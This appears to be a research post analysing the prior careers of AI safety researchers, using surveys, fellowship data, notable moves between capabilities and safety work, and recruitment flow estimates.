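AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30, about 40% had been involved for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, asked about people's current roles, personalities and opinions, but its write-up doesn't break down their previous careers. The company also released the anonymised answers, which could be checked for career information. No newer survey of working researchers that fills this gap has been found.

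AE Studio did not ask about earlier jobs, and its sample may not represent the field. It recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites popular with people who worry about existential risk. A professor who studies how models fail but reads neither site would probably never have seen the invitation. Most safety papers at the large machine learning conferences come from outside the recognised safety organisations, so the survey could have missed many people who had spent their whole careers in universities.

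The survey may also have included some people who were not yet established researchers. Respondents named MATS, AI Safety Camp and the Astra Fellowship among their organisations, and all three train newcomers. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and its list of donations covers 93 part-time or full-time researchers. The other 30 or so respondents may have been ineligible or may not have chosen a charity.

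Gender gives some idea of how much the choice of sample matters, without the problems of classifying careers. Women made up roughly 10% of AE Studio's sample, but 28% of the people who finished ARENA's three most recent rounds (23 of 82). The field may have changed between 2024 and 2026, and ARENA's admissions may differ from hiring elsewhere. But samples that differ this much on gender could easily differ as much on previous careers.

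An older survey asked about careers, but only in broad terms. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022) includes data collected in early 2021 by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Respondents chose what best described their current situation, and the analysis sorted them into industry and academia. The split depended on which question they answered. Industry made up 74% of those who answered a question about what would help them (89 in industry, 31 in academia), but 58% of those who said what information they were missing (38 in industry, 27 in academia).

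The respondents were people interested in AI safety, and many presumably never worked in it. In a comment on the analysis, one of the survey's organisers estimated from the timing of responses that half of them came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. "Industry" could also mean anything from training neural networks to maintaining a bank's website. The figures suggest that interest in the field extended beyond universities in 2021, but they don't show what that year's researchers had done before.

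Interviews provide more detail about fewer people. *How to become an AI safety researcher* describes the paths of 11 researchers from different organisations and subfields, based on interviews with them. The guide warns that they were not a random sample and that survivorship bias may matter, since people who tried to enter the field and failed were not interviewed. Such accounts can show that a route exists, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the field took it.

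### Degrees among fellows

Fellowships know more about their participants than survey organisers do, because everyone has to fill in an application. MATS, the large training fellowship whose data McAleese used in his 2025 count, has mostly published figures on education. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported them for the 60 people in its summer 2023 programme, and MATS reported them for the 63 people in the following winter's programme. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave more recent figures around the start of 2026 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

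| MATS participants | People | Had a doctorate | Were studying for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 13% | 10% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10% | 18% |
| Alumni who answered a 2024 survey | 72 | 20% | no figure |
| Fellows as Kidd described them | no figure | about 15% | no figure |

MATS reported that 28% of the 63 people in the winter programme had a doctorate or were in a doctoral programme. The 10% figure describes the same group. ARENA publishes only the combined figure, which was 26% in its September 2025 round, 24% in January 2026 and 46% in May 2026. Apart from ARENA's May 2026 round, about a quarter of the people in these programmes had or were pursuing a doctorate.

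Students of all kinds made up 30% of MATS's summer 2023 programme and 48% of the next one. Kidd said that the median fellow was 27 and that about 20% had no bachelor's degree yet, though the oldest recent fellow was between 55 and 60. At ARENA, participants in one round ranged from an 18-year-old student to a 53-year-old who had worked in software, management consulting and academia. The many fellows in their early twenties had only been students before, so a long list of job categories is of little use for describing them.

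The 20% for MATS alumni is higher than the share in either of the two programmes, possibly because some alumni finished their doctorates after taking part. The earliest programmes may also have admitted more people with doctorates, or alumni with doctorates may have been more likely to respond. Only 46% of the alumni MATS studied responded, so about 85 did not.

Those missing answers could change the result a lot. If 20% of the 72 respondents (about 14 people) had a doctorate, the share among all 157 or so alumni could be anywhere from 9%, if nobody else had one, to 63%, if everybody else did. Neither extreme is believable. More realistically, if between 10% and 30% of the missing alumni had doctorates, the overall share would be between 15% and 25%.

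MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. According to an analysis of MATS's results, engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to take part. People who entered the field from an unusual background and then left are probably underrepresented.

A degree is also weak evidence of the kind of work somebody has done. ARENA's latest round included participants trained in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and a table of highest degrees would group them with people who had doctorates in machine learning. MATS (2026) tells applicants that machine learning experience is helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. MATS doesn't publish shares by subject, so "many" could mean 10% or 60%. Some of these fellows do policy work and would not belong in a count of technical researchers.

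### Jobs among fellows

ARENA is the only programme here that has published its participants' previous occupations. Of the 82 participants in its last three rounds, 14 (17%) were software engineers and 34 (41%) were full-time students, including doctoral students. Twelve already worked in AI safety or had recently been on a fellowship, rising from one to three to eight over the three rounds. The rest were mostly data scientists, cybersecurity specialists and people listed as "other". The categories for the January 2026 round add up to 30, but only 29 people took part, so one person was probably counted twice.

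ARENA wrote that a large proportion of its January participants were mid-career software engineers who wanted to change fields. Five months later, it wrote that a large proportion were doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who wanted to leave academia. The applicant pool may have changed, since applications rose from about 370 to 571. But in groups this small, one person changes a share by almost four percentage points, so a few different admission decisions could have produced much of the difference.

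MATS has a related figure from its winter 2023–24 programme, when it asked participants what they would most likely have done that winter if MATS had not existed. The answers included:

- independent alignment research without a mentor (24%)
- a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%)
- independent alignment research with a mentor (13%)
- classes (13%)

The 21% is only a rough indication of how many came from the technology industry, because it covers what participants would otherwise have done rather than their past jobs. It would include a student who expected to join a software company after graduating, but not an engineer who had already resigned to do independent research. It also combines groups that would be better separated, since one participant would have carried on as a machine learning research engineer and another would have had "a regular software development job".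 MATS describes the question in one place as allowing several answers and in another as asking for the best single category, so the percentages may overlap.

No comparable figures were found for Anthropic's AI safety research fellowship. MATS lists the kinds of people it admits, from undergraduates to senior researchers and technical leads in industry, but not how many of each.

### Why a fellowship is not the field

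Each programme's intake reflects what it teaches and whom it selects. ARENA teaches the basics of machine learning, so an experienced machine learning researcher has little reason to apply. Participants in its latest round rated their skill with PyTorch, a software library used to build neural networks, at 4.3 out of 10 on average when they arrived. Only two skipped the optional first week on fundamentals. Counting the machine learning specialists in an ARENA round would therefore almost certainly underestimate how common they are in the field.

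ARENA also selects for programming ability, and it advertises mainly through AI safety channels and the 80,000 Hours job board, which should favour people who already know about the field. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. It described its ideal candidate as having research experience at postgraduate level, although some mentors accepted engineering experience instead. Mentors largely decide whom MATS admits, so a different set of mentors might have chosen a noticeably different mix from the same applicants.

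Even if a programme admits a fair cross-section of newcomers, they can also differ from the people already in the field. For example, a field might have 400 researchers who have been there for years, 60% of whom have doctorates, and 200 who arrived recently through fellowships, 15% of whom do. In total, 270 of the 600 researchers (240 + 30), or 45%, would have doctorates, but an estimate based on fellows alone would be 15%.

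These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect a gap in that direction. 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of research leads in technical AI safety have a doctorate. It tells strong software engineers that they could apply immediately for jobs running experiments, even without a machine learning background, and suggests theoretical work for people who are very strong in mathematics. So backgrounds probably vary a lot with seniority and type of research. A sample with few research leads will include too few people with doctorates, and one drawn from theory groups too many mathematicians.

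Combining data from several fellowships would count some people more than once, because people often attend more than one. MATS recommends ARENA to applicants who want to improve their technical skills. A software engineer who completes ARENA and joins MATS a year later would appear twice, first as a software engineer and then perhaps as someone already working in AI safety. Some fellows also never go on to work in the field, so a breakdown of the field shouldn't include their backgrounds.

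### The published shares side by side

In the table below, "university" means students, including doctoral students, except in the 2021 survey, where it means anyone in academia. A dash means that no published figure was found.

| Group and date | People | Machine learning | University | Software engineering | Already in AI safety | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support survey, 2021 | 65 or 120 | – | 26–42% | – | – | 58–74%, all "industry" |
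| MATS, summer 2023 | 60 | – | 30% | – | – | – |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | – | 48% | – | – | – |
| AE Studio survey, 2024 | about 125 | – | – | – | – | – |
| ARENA, September 2025 | 27 | – | 41% | 22% | 4% | 33% |
| ARENA, January 2026 | 29 | – | 45% | 24% | 10% | 24% |
| ARENA, May 2026 | 26 | – | 38% | 4% | 31% | 27% |
| Anthropic's fellowship | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Everyone in technical AI safety | – | – | – | – | – | – |

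In the groups with available figures, 26% to 48% of people were students or academics, and 4% to 24% were software engineers. The range for students and academics is more credible because it comes from three organisations, while every software engineering figure comes from ARENA. Both ranges describe people who were entering the field or considering it, so the shares among all working researchers could fall outside them.

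The empty machine learning column is the most serious gap. Because the field studies machine learning systems, it presumably recruits many people who used to build them, including some who had worked on making AI more capable. The closest published count of these people is ARENA's four data scientists, whom the table puts under "other". Even a precise count of software engineers would not show how many had trained a model before.

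### A study that would answer the question

Someone could settle much of this by drawing a random sample of researchers, reconstructing their careers from public sources, and classifying everyone by the same rule. The hardest part would probably be making the list to draw from. McAleese's table of organisations is a good start, but it would leave out many university researchers, so the list should also include people who regularly publish safety papers. Anyone found in both sources should be listed only once, because a duplicate would double their chance of selection. AI companies don't publish lists of their safety staff, so those names would have to come from papers and professional profiles, and some would be missing.

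The sample should be drawn at random from the whole list of people. Picking organisations at random and then one person from each would make a researcher on a five-person team ten times as likely to be selected as one on a 50-person team, so the results would mostly describe small nonprofits.

Staff pages usually describe people's current work and mention at most one or two earlier steps in their careers. For example, the biography of Apollo Research's chief executive on the MATS website lists a doctorate in machine learning and independent alignment research, but readers can't tell whether he had any other job before or between them. CVs, personal websites and professional profiles give fuller histories, but they are easier to find for academics, who have to publicise their careers, than for engineers. A study that dropped everyone with an incomplete history would therefore overstate the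 share of researchers who came from universities.

The study should record each person's degrees and jobs, with dates. It could then classify people by the last full-time position they held for at least six months before their first safety job or fellowship, counting full-time study as a position. The physicist in the earlier example would count as a software engineer. Machine learning experience should be a separate yes-or-no question, so that a doctoral student who trained models counts under both headings. Two people should classify each career independently and publish how often they agreed. Anyone who preferred to classify people by highest degree or longest job could use the full histories to recalculate the shares.

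Two hundred people would be enough for a useful answer. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a share of 50% in a sample of 200, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points. The margin is smaller for shares further from 50%, and would be about four points for a share of 10%.

| Random sample | Margin for a share near 50% |
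|---|---|
| 26 people, the size of one ARENA round | 19 points |
| 50 people | 14 points |
| 125 people, the size of AE Studio's sample | 9 points |
| 200 people | 7 points |
| 800 people | 3.5 points |

AE Studio's sample would be large enough for many purposes if its members had been chosen at random. But they volunteered, so the nine-point margin of error doesn't apply, and recruiting another thousand volunteers the same way would not remove the bias.

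If the field has only about 600 people, a sample of 200 would cover a third of it, which would reduce the margin of error from seven points to a little under six. Comparisons within the sample would be much less exact. If 50 of the 200 worked at AI companies, the margin for that group would be about 14 points. A study comparing companies with universities should include extra people from the smaller group and adjust for this when calculating the overall share.

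Missing career histories could distort the results as much as sampling error. Suppose the study finds full histories for 170 of the 200 people, and half of those 170 came from universities. If none of the other 30 did, the share in the whole sample would be 42.5%, and if all of them did, it would be 57.5%. That is an uncertainty of 7.5 points in either direction, slightly more than the sampling error. Increasing the sample to 300 would reduce the sampling error by only about one point and would not fill in the missing histories. Emailing those 30 people to ask what they did before would probably help more.

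## Moves between capabilities research and safety research

Not everyone with a background in machine learning has done capabilities research. One doctoral student may have trained models to read X-rays, while another found a way to train large language models at half the cost. If both took jobs in AI safety, a careers survey would put them in the same category, even though only the second had worked on making AI more capable in general. No survey of the field seems to make this distinction, so the evidence about switching comes from individual careers and from studies of what machine learning researchers think about safety.

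### Who counts as a capabilities researcher

Benjamin Todd estimated in 2022 that more than 100,000 people worked on capabilities, apparently counting everyone in machine learning research. In a footnote to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese objects that his own figure would be far lower, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward. He gives no number, but he is almost certain that they outnumber safety researchers. A 2018 forum estimate of about 10,000 capabilities researchers may be closer to the number under McAleese's definition, but it predates most of the hiring at AI companies.

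*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, measures a different group more carefully. It estimates that the United States had 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. CSET trained a classifier to recognise job postings for people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people do such work. This definition could include an engineer who adapts an existing model for an insurance company without advancing the state of the art, and it probably includes some safety engineers.

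The choice of group makes a large difference to how common switching looks. A field of 604 people that grows by 30% a year gains about 180. Suppose all of them came from capabilities research:

| Pool of possible switchers | Size | Share who would have to switch each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 forum estimate | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| Todd, 2022 | 100,000 | 0.18% |
| US AI development workers, 2026 | 519,000 | 0.03% |

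Even in the smallest pool, fewer than one person in 50 would have to move. Former capabilities researchers could therefore make up most of the safety field even though their old colleagues rarely saw anyone leave.

### Work that serves both purposes

Training on human feedback is used for both safety and product development. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists it among the techniques the company then used to align AI, though the company expected it to fail for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI might count an engineer who improves the technique as a safety researcher, while a critic might call the same work capabilities research. The engineer could also appear to switch fields just because a manager renamed the team.

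Interpretability and evaluation raise the same problem. A researcher who studies a model's internals might find signs of deception, or might find and fix the cause of its arithmetic errors. Developers can use a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack to detect a danger, but somebody could also try to raise the model's score on it. Roytburg and Miller note that researchers often use benchmarks and attacks on models as stand-ins for the values they want a system to have, and that critics call this "safetywashing".

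The main goal of OpenAI's new team was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Such a model could presumably do a good deal of capabilities research too.

Safety research probably overlaps more with product work than it used to. Silva and Oduro found that papers on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Companies that sell chatbots need much of this research anyway. Over the same period, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and it has little obvious commercial use.

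Researchers' own descriptions are a poor guide to whether they work on safety or capabilities, since many would rather call their work safety, and the work's effects may take years to appear. A practical compromise is to classify each project by what would count as success. A method for detecting deception can succeed even if the model becomes no more capable, while a training method that the company judges by customer ratings probably can't. By this test, researchers switch fields when the measure of success for their work changes, whether or not they change employers.

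### Moves into safety

Anthropic's founding in 2021 is the best-known case and one of the hardest to classify. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that its founders were former OpenAI researchers who cited concerns about governance when they left. The company has one of the larger safety teams in the field but also trains some of the world's most capable models. Founders who kept training models were doing the same kind of research for a new employer, perhaps with different motives. Alberto argues in *The Singularity Paradox* that the founders of several AI companies each wanted to stop an earlier company from winning. If so, researchers who leave a company over safety can add another competitor to the race.

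OpenAI tried to get its own researchers to switch to safety research without leaving the company. On 5 July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It called this fundamentally a machine learning problem and told successful researchers who had never worked on alignment that it was "your time to make the switch". The team combined OpenAI's previous alignment staff with researchers from elsewhere in the company, but OpenAI didn't say how many came from each, so the number who switched is unknown. The clearest case is Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who made alignment his main research focus and led the team with Jan Leike.

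Yoshua Bengio turned to AI safety after a career at the centre of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he says he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. The release of ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed, and he decided to devote himself to reducing its risks. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. He reports that the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in autumn 2026.

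In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could monitor other systems. He has since extended the design to agents, which are systems that act on their own. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he argues that the design might be both more capable and more honest than current ones. Critics doubt that the safety guarantees would hold in practice, and think the design may arrive too late to matter. If Bengio is right about its capabilities, LawZero's research would also serve both capabilities and safety, although he plainly switched to safety research, judged by his aims.

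### What persuades machine learning researchers

Bengio's account is one person's memory of why he changed his mind. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, sought broader evidence by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. All but five had submitted papers to one of two large machine learning conferences. Gates presented the arguments that very capable systems might not do what their designers intended and might resist being shut down.

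Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. But Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. If nobody else was interested, the share of all 97 people would be 13%. Almost all of those interested said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or better incentives. Those who weren't interested often had other research priorities or thought their skills didn't fit.

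Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work, which could mean anything from starting a research project to raising the subject in a meeting. The people who agreed to talk may also have been unusually open to persuasion. Gates's invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced this bias, but usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied. Gates thought those who did were disproportionately sociable people with time to spare, or people who wanted the payment.

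In a smaller pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 randomly selected conference authors rated eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear. The ranking near the top means little, since average scores of 5.7 and 5.4 out of 7 could easily differ by chance. Everyone also received the readings in the same order. One commenter noticed that the most popular pieces tended to be less direct about existential risk, and worried that they might attract people to less relevant topics.

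For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 answered. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

Field found that the least concerned respondents knew least about ideas from AI safety. For instance, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field concludes that outreach should start by explaining such concepts. But causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also assigned participants at random to one of four readings and compared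 their opinions before and after. With about 28 people per reading, the study could detect only a large difference between the texts.

Larger surveys confirm that sympathy for safety research is common. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, 72% wanted it to have higher priority (cited in Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*), as did a strong majority of the 524 researchers in an earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of these people presumably continued their own research, so approval is a poor predictor of who will switch to safety research.

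To encourage experienced machine learning professionals to get involved in AI safety, the nonprofit Arkose held one-to-one calls, averaging 37 minutes, with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It found many of them by emailing conference authors, and about 2.3% of the people it contacted responded. Of the 52% of participants who gave feedback straight after their first call, 78% (about 41% of all participants) said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

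"Accelerated" usually meant a modest change. Arkose's interim figures cover 223 calls and feedback from 115 people. The most common answer, given by 42 people, was that the call had sped things up by one to three months. Three people reported a significant change of trajectory. People also gave these impressions straight after a call, and Arkose, which closed for lack of funding, has not published how many participants later took safety jobs.

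### Departures and moves in the other direction

OpenAI's attempt to recruit its own researchers to safety work lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the departures had raised fears that the company's safety team was gradually losing staff. Six days later, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the computing power it promised the team.

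Sutskever went on to found a startup, Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build the kind of system that his old team was preparing to control. His move could be classified as a return to capabilities research or as a continuation of his safety work. Clear cases of safety researchers moving to capabilities work are hard to find, but they may not be rare, since someone who transfers from an evaluation team to a model-training team has no reason to announce it.

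The resignations of 2026 were much more public, and press lists of them include people from both capabilities and safety work. In February, Mrinank Sharma left his post as Anthropic's head of safeguards research. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, mainly over its plans for advertising. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that his job was training new models. He had done such work for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was leaving capabilities research.

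So was Robert O'Callahan's. He left Google DeepMind, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast, as he explains in a statement in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Joe Benton did leave a safety team, at Anthropic, but for another safety organisation, METR. The table shows how some of these moves change the number of researchers on each side:

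| Person | Move | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, 2023 | chief scientist to co-leader of Superalignment | +1 | −1 |
| Yoshua Bengio, after ChatGPT | deep learning to AI safety | +1 | −1 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | catastrophic-risk work, from Anthropic to OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| Mrinank Sharma, 2026 | safeguards research to writing and poetry | −1 | 0 |
| Joe Benton, 2026 | Anthropic's safety team to METR | 0 | 0 |
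| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | model training to outside the industry | 0 | −1 |
| Robert O'Callahan, 2026 | AI chips to no announced job | 0 | −1, or 0 if chip designers don't count |

Four people in the table left a company in 2026, but only Sharma's departure reduced the number of safety researchers. David Robinson's might have too, depending on who counts as a safety researcher. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October, saying in a statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

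OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same month. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company accused them of a breach of trust over sensitive information, and that they dispute the accusation. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argues in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that the accusations now seem false.

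Publicity is a poor guide to how many people leave. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* names six people who left in the autumn: Coxon, O'Callahan, Benton, Robinson, and Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind. Even if the last four all worked on safety, they would be about 1% of the 373 people Glass.ai counted at the large companies. Ordinary turnover is probably several times higher, and most people who change jobs don't publish their reasons.

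### Is a safety job at a frontier company a move away from capabilities?

In October 2026 Bengio called on researchers who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He accepts there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he says LawZero and groups like it need more people.

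In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that his former colleagues think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He believes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that the public can't judge the danger while only the companies can see their most advanced systems. He therefore chose to evaluate them from outside. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, so people who leave and people who stay can evidently hold similar views of the risk.

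Alexander argues for staying. He supports a global pause in AI development but doubts it will happen. Without one, he wants the more careful companies to build powerful AI before their rivals and use the lead to make it safe, which they can't do if their safety-minded staff have quit. He also thinks employees have bargaining power, because companies can't easily replace skilled AI researchers. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, jointly refuse to build a model design that is harder to monitor. This gives capabilities researchers a stronger reason to stay than safety researchers have, because it is capabilities researchers who could stop the work.

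Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is effectively the same as an open race for dominance. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up so that nobody worse gets there first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he agrees that a complete walkout would damage the companies' ability to make AI safe, but thinks that a few more resignations could help or harm.

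Much depends on how a company responds when its safety team shrinks. If it won't release a model until the team has fixed the worst faults, having fewer people could delay the release, which would support Bengio's advice. Or the company could lower its standard and release a more dangerous model on time, as Alexander would fear. The response may vary by company and even by model, and outsiders seldom see how companies make these decisions.

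Staying and leaving can also work together. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants more employees to object from inside and sometimes to quit publicly. He thinks companies respond partly because they fear losing staff they need. That threat works only if some people who care about safety have joined and the company needs them. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon said in November that he might have had more impact by staying at Anthropic and doing safety research, and that he might go back.

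A company could also reassign its capabilities researchers to safety. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company temporarily stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and product work. If a company moved 200 researchers to alignment, a field of 604 would immediately grow by a third, more than it usually grows in a year. But under Irving's plan, training would resume if competitors didn't also pause, and many of the 200 might then return to their old work.

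## What the numbers say about recruitment

A count of researchers gives the field's stock, the number of people at work at one time. The stock changes through flows of people in and out:

next year's stock = this year's stock − leavers + entrants

Nobody publishes how many people enter or leave technical AI safety each year, but a growth rate and a guess at the share who leave imply a number of entrants. If a field of 600 people grows by 21% a year, the lower of McAleese's two fitted rates, and 10% leave each year, it needs 126 entrants to grow and 60 to replace the leavers, or 186 in total. Researchers who move between safety organisations don't affect the total.

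| Growth per year | 5% leave | 10% leave | 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 156 | 186 | 246 |
| 30% | 210 | 240 | 300 |
| 40% | 270 | 300 | 360 |

The 10% annual loss rate is an assumption, and the available check on it is crude. MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If all of them initially joined the field, they finished the programme two years ago on average, and 80% are still in the field, then about 10.6% left each year. Some alumni probably never joined, which would mean a lower loss rate among those who did.

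### Ten times too many graduates

The April 2026 review of AI safety hiring forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them went into AI safety, as MATS reports for its alumni, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. That is roughly nine to eleven times the 186 entrants in the example and would more than triple a field of 600, so the three figures can't all describe the same field.

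Some people attend more than one fellowship. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay's study of 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, found that 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did another afterwards. Clay was surprised that so few had done one before, and that so many did another afterwards, since all nine programmes could lead straight to a job. At ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, 20% went on to another programme. Clay probably undercounted repeats, since people are less likely to list a minor programme on LinkedIn. In ARENA's May 2026 round, 31% of participants already worked in AI safety or had recently been on a fellowship. Even if 30% of the 2026 graduates had done a fellowship before, about 1,400 to 1,750 would be first-time fellows.

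Other graduates go into policy, which McAleese counts separately. Three of Clay's nine fellowships (GovAI, Talos and IAPS) focus on governance, and they supplied 192 of the 647 profiles, or 30%. The hiring review estimated policy fellows separately, in the mid-hundreds a year, but warned that its sources sometimes included policy research under "research". The share of policy fellows to subtract from the review's total could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 30%.

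Many people who work on AI safety after a fellowship don't have a job in it. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents worked on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. Others had returned to a doctorate. McAleese's 2025 table leaves out nearly all independent researchers, so a graduate can work on AI safety without being counted in it.

MATS may also place a larger share of its alumni than other programmes do, because it is one of the most prestigious fellowships and runs full-time and in person. SPAR is remote, can be done part-time, and accepted about 300 people in a single round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Someone who does ten hours of research a week alongside a degree may be years away from a first job, so a large part-time programme can produce many graduates while adding few researchers to the field.

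These deductions can be combined, starting from the middle of the hiring review's range:

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Graduates expected in 2026 | 2,250 |
| Remove 20% who had done a fellowship before | 1,800 |
| Remove 30% who go into policy | 1,260 |
| Keep the 49% with a job or internship | 617 |

The remaining 617 are more than three times the 186 entrants. If the field grows 30% a year after losing 10% of its people, entrants equal 40% of its size, so 617 entrants would imply a field of about 1,540 people. If only 25% of the 1,260 found a job, because most programmes place fewer people than MATS, there would be 315 entrants and a field of about 790. Including people who join without a fellowship would raise both estimates of the field's size.

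McAleese's technical total of 600 also looks too low when compared with the number of MATS alumni. A reader of Clay's analysis quoted a count of 446. If 80% of them work on AI safety, that is 357 people, or 59% of McAleese's total, from one programme. Removing independent researchers in the proportion MATS found in 2024 leaves about 224, or 37%. Some of those do policy work, but it seems unlikely that one fellowship trained over a third of the field.

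Clay's data lead to a similar problem. Clay thinks the 647 profiles cover a third to a half of the alumni of the nine programmes. If 80% of the missing alumni also work in AI safety, the total would be between 1,035 and 1,550 people. McAleese counted 1,100 people in technical and non-technical work together, so few or none of them could be people who had never done one of these fellowships. Either the missing alumni left the field much more often than the profiled ones, or McAleese's count is too low, and both are probably true to some extent.

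Job advertisements suggest that the number of technical entrants each year is in the hundreds. An analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board found 1,571 AI safety and security postings that listed research skills in the three years to March 2026. Of these, 414 also listed policy skills, which leaves 1,157, or about 390 a year. Employers fill many jobs without using the board, and people already in the field take some of the jobs advertised there. Still, 390 a year is within the range of 186 to 617 and far below 2,000.

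### Alumni studies and who answered them

Programmes report outcomes in different ways, and none of the studies has a comparison group of similar people who didn't take part. MATS has surveyed its alumni twice. Clay searched LinkedIn, and Anthropic gives a single figure for its fellowship. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, followed up the people it accepted for its 2022 alignment course.

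| Participants | Method | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | survey, 2024 | 72 people, 46% of alumni | 49% in alignment jobs or internships, 29% independent |
| MATS, all programmes | survey, 2025 | 123 people, response rate not given | most at AI safety organisations |
| Nine fellowships | LinkedIn profiles | 647 people, perhaps a third to a half | about 80% in AI safety |
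| BlueDot, 2022 | online search and survey | 342 people accepted | 5% in AI safety before, about 36% by early 2024 |
| Anthropic fellows | company statement | not given | over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety |

The missing answers to MATS's 2024 survey matter as much for jobs as for degrees. The share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 who didn't respond did so, to 90%, if all of them did. The 2025 survey doesn't narrow this range. MATS's analysis of it gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50% to over 80% in the text and 83% to 100% in the table, depending on the cohort. MATS recommends treating the survey as an upper bound.

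Clay reached the 80% figure by quickly judging, partly with AI tools, whether each person's job counted as AI safety, and describes it as a rough indication. The bigger problem is that people choose what to put on LinkedIn. A reader pointed out that alumni who had left AI safety might no longer mention a fellowship that means little to their new employers. If none of the missing alumni worked in the field, the true share would be 27% to 40%. The reader also thought some senior researchers might remove the fellowship to avoid unwanted messages, which would make the figure too low, but expected this to be less common.

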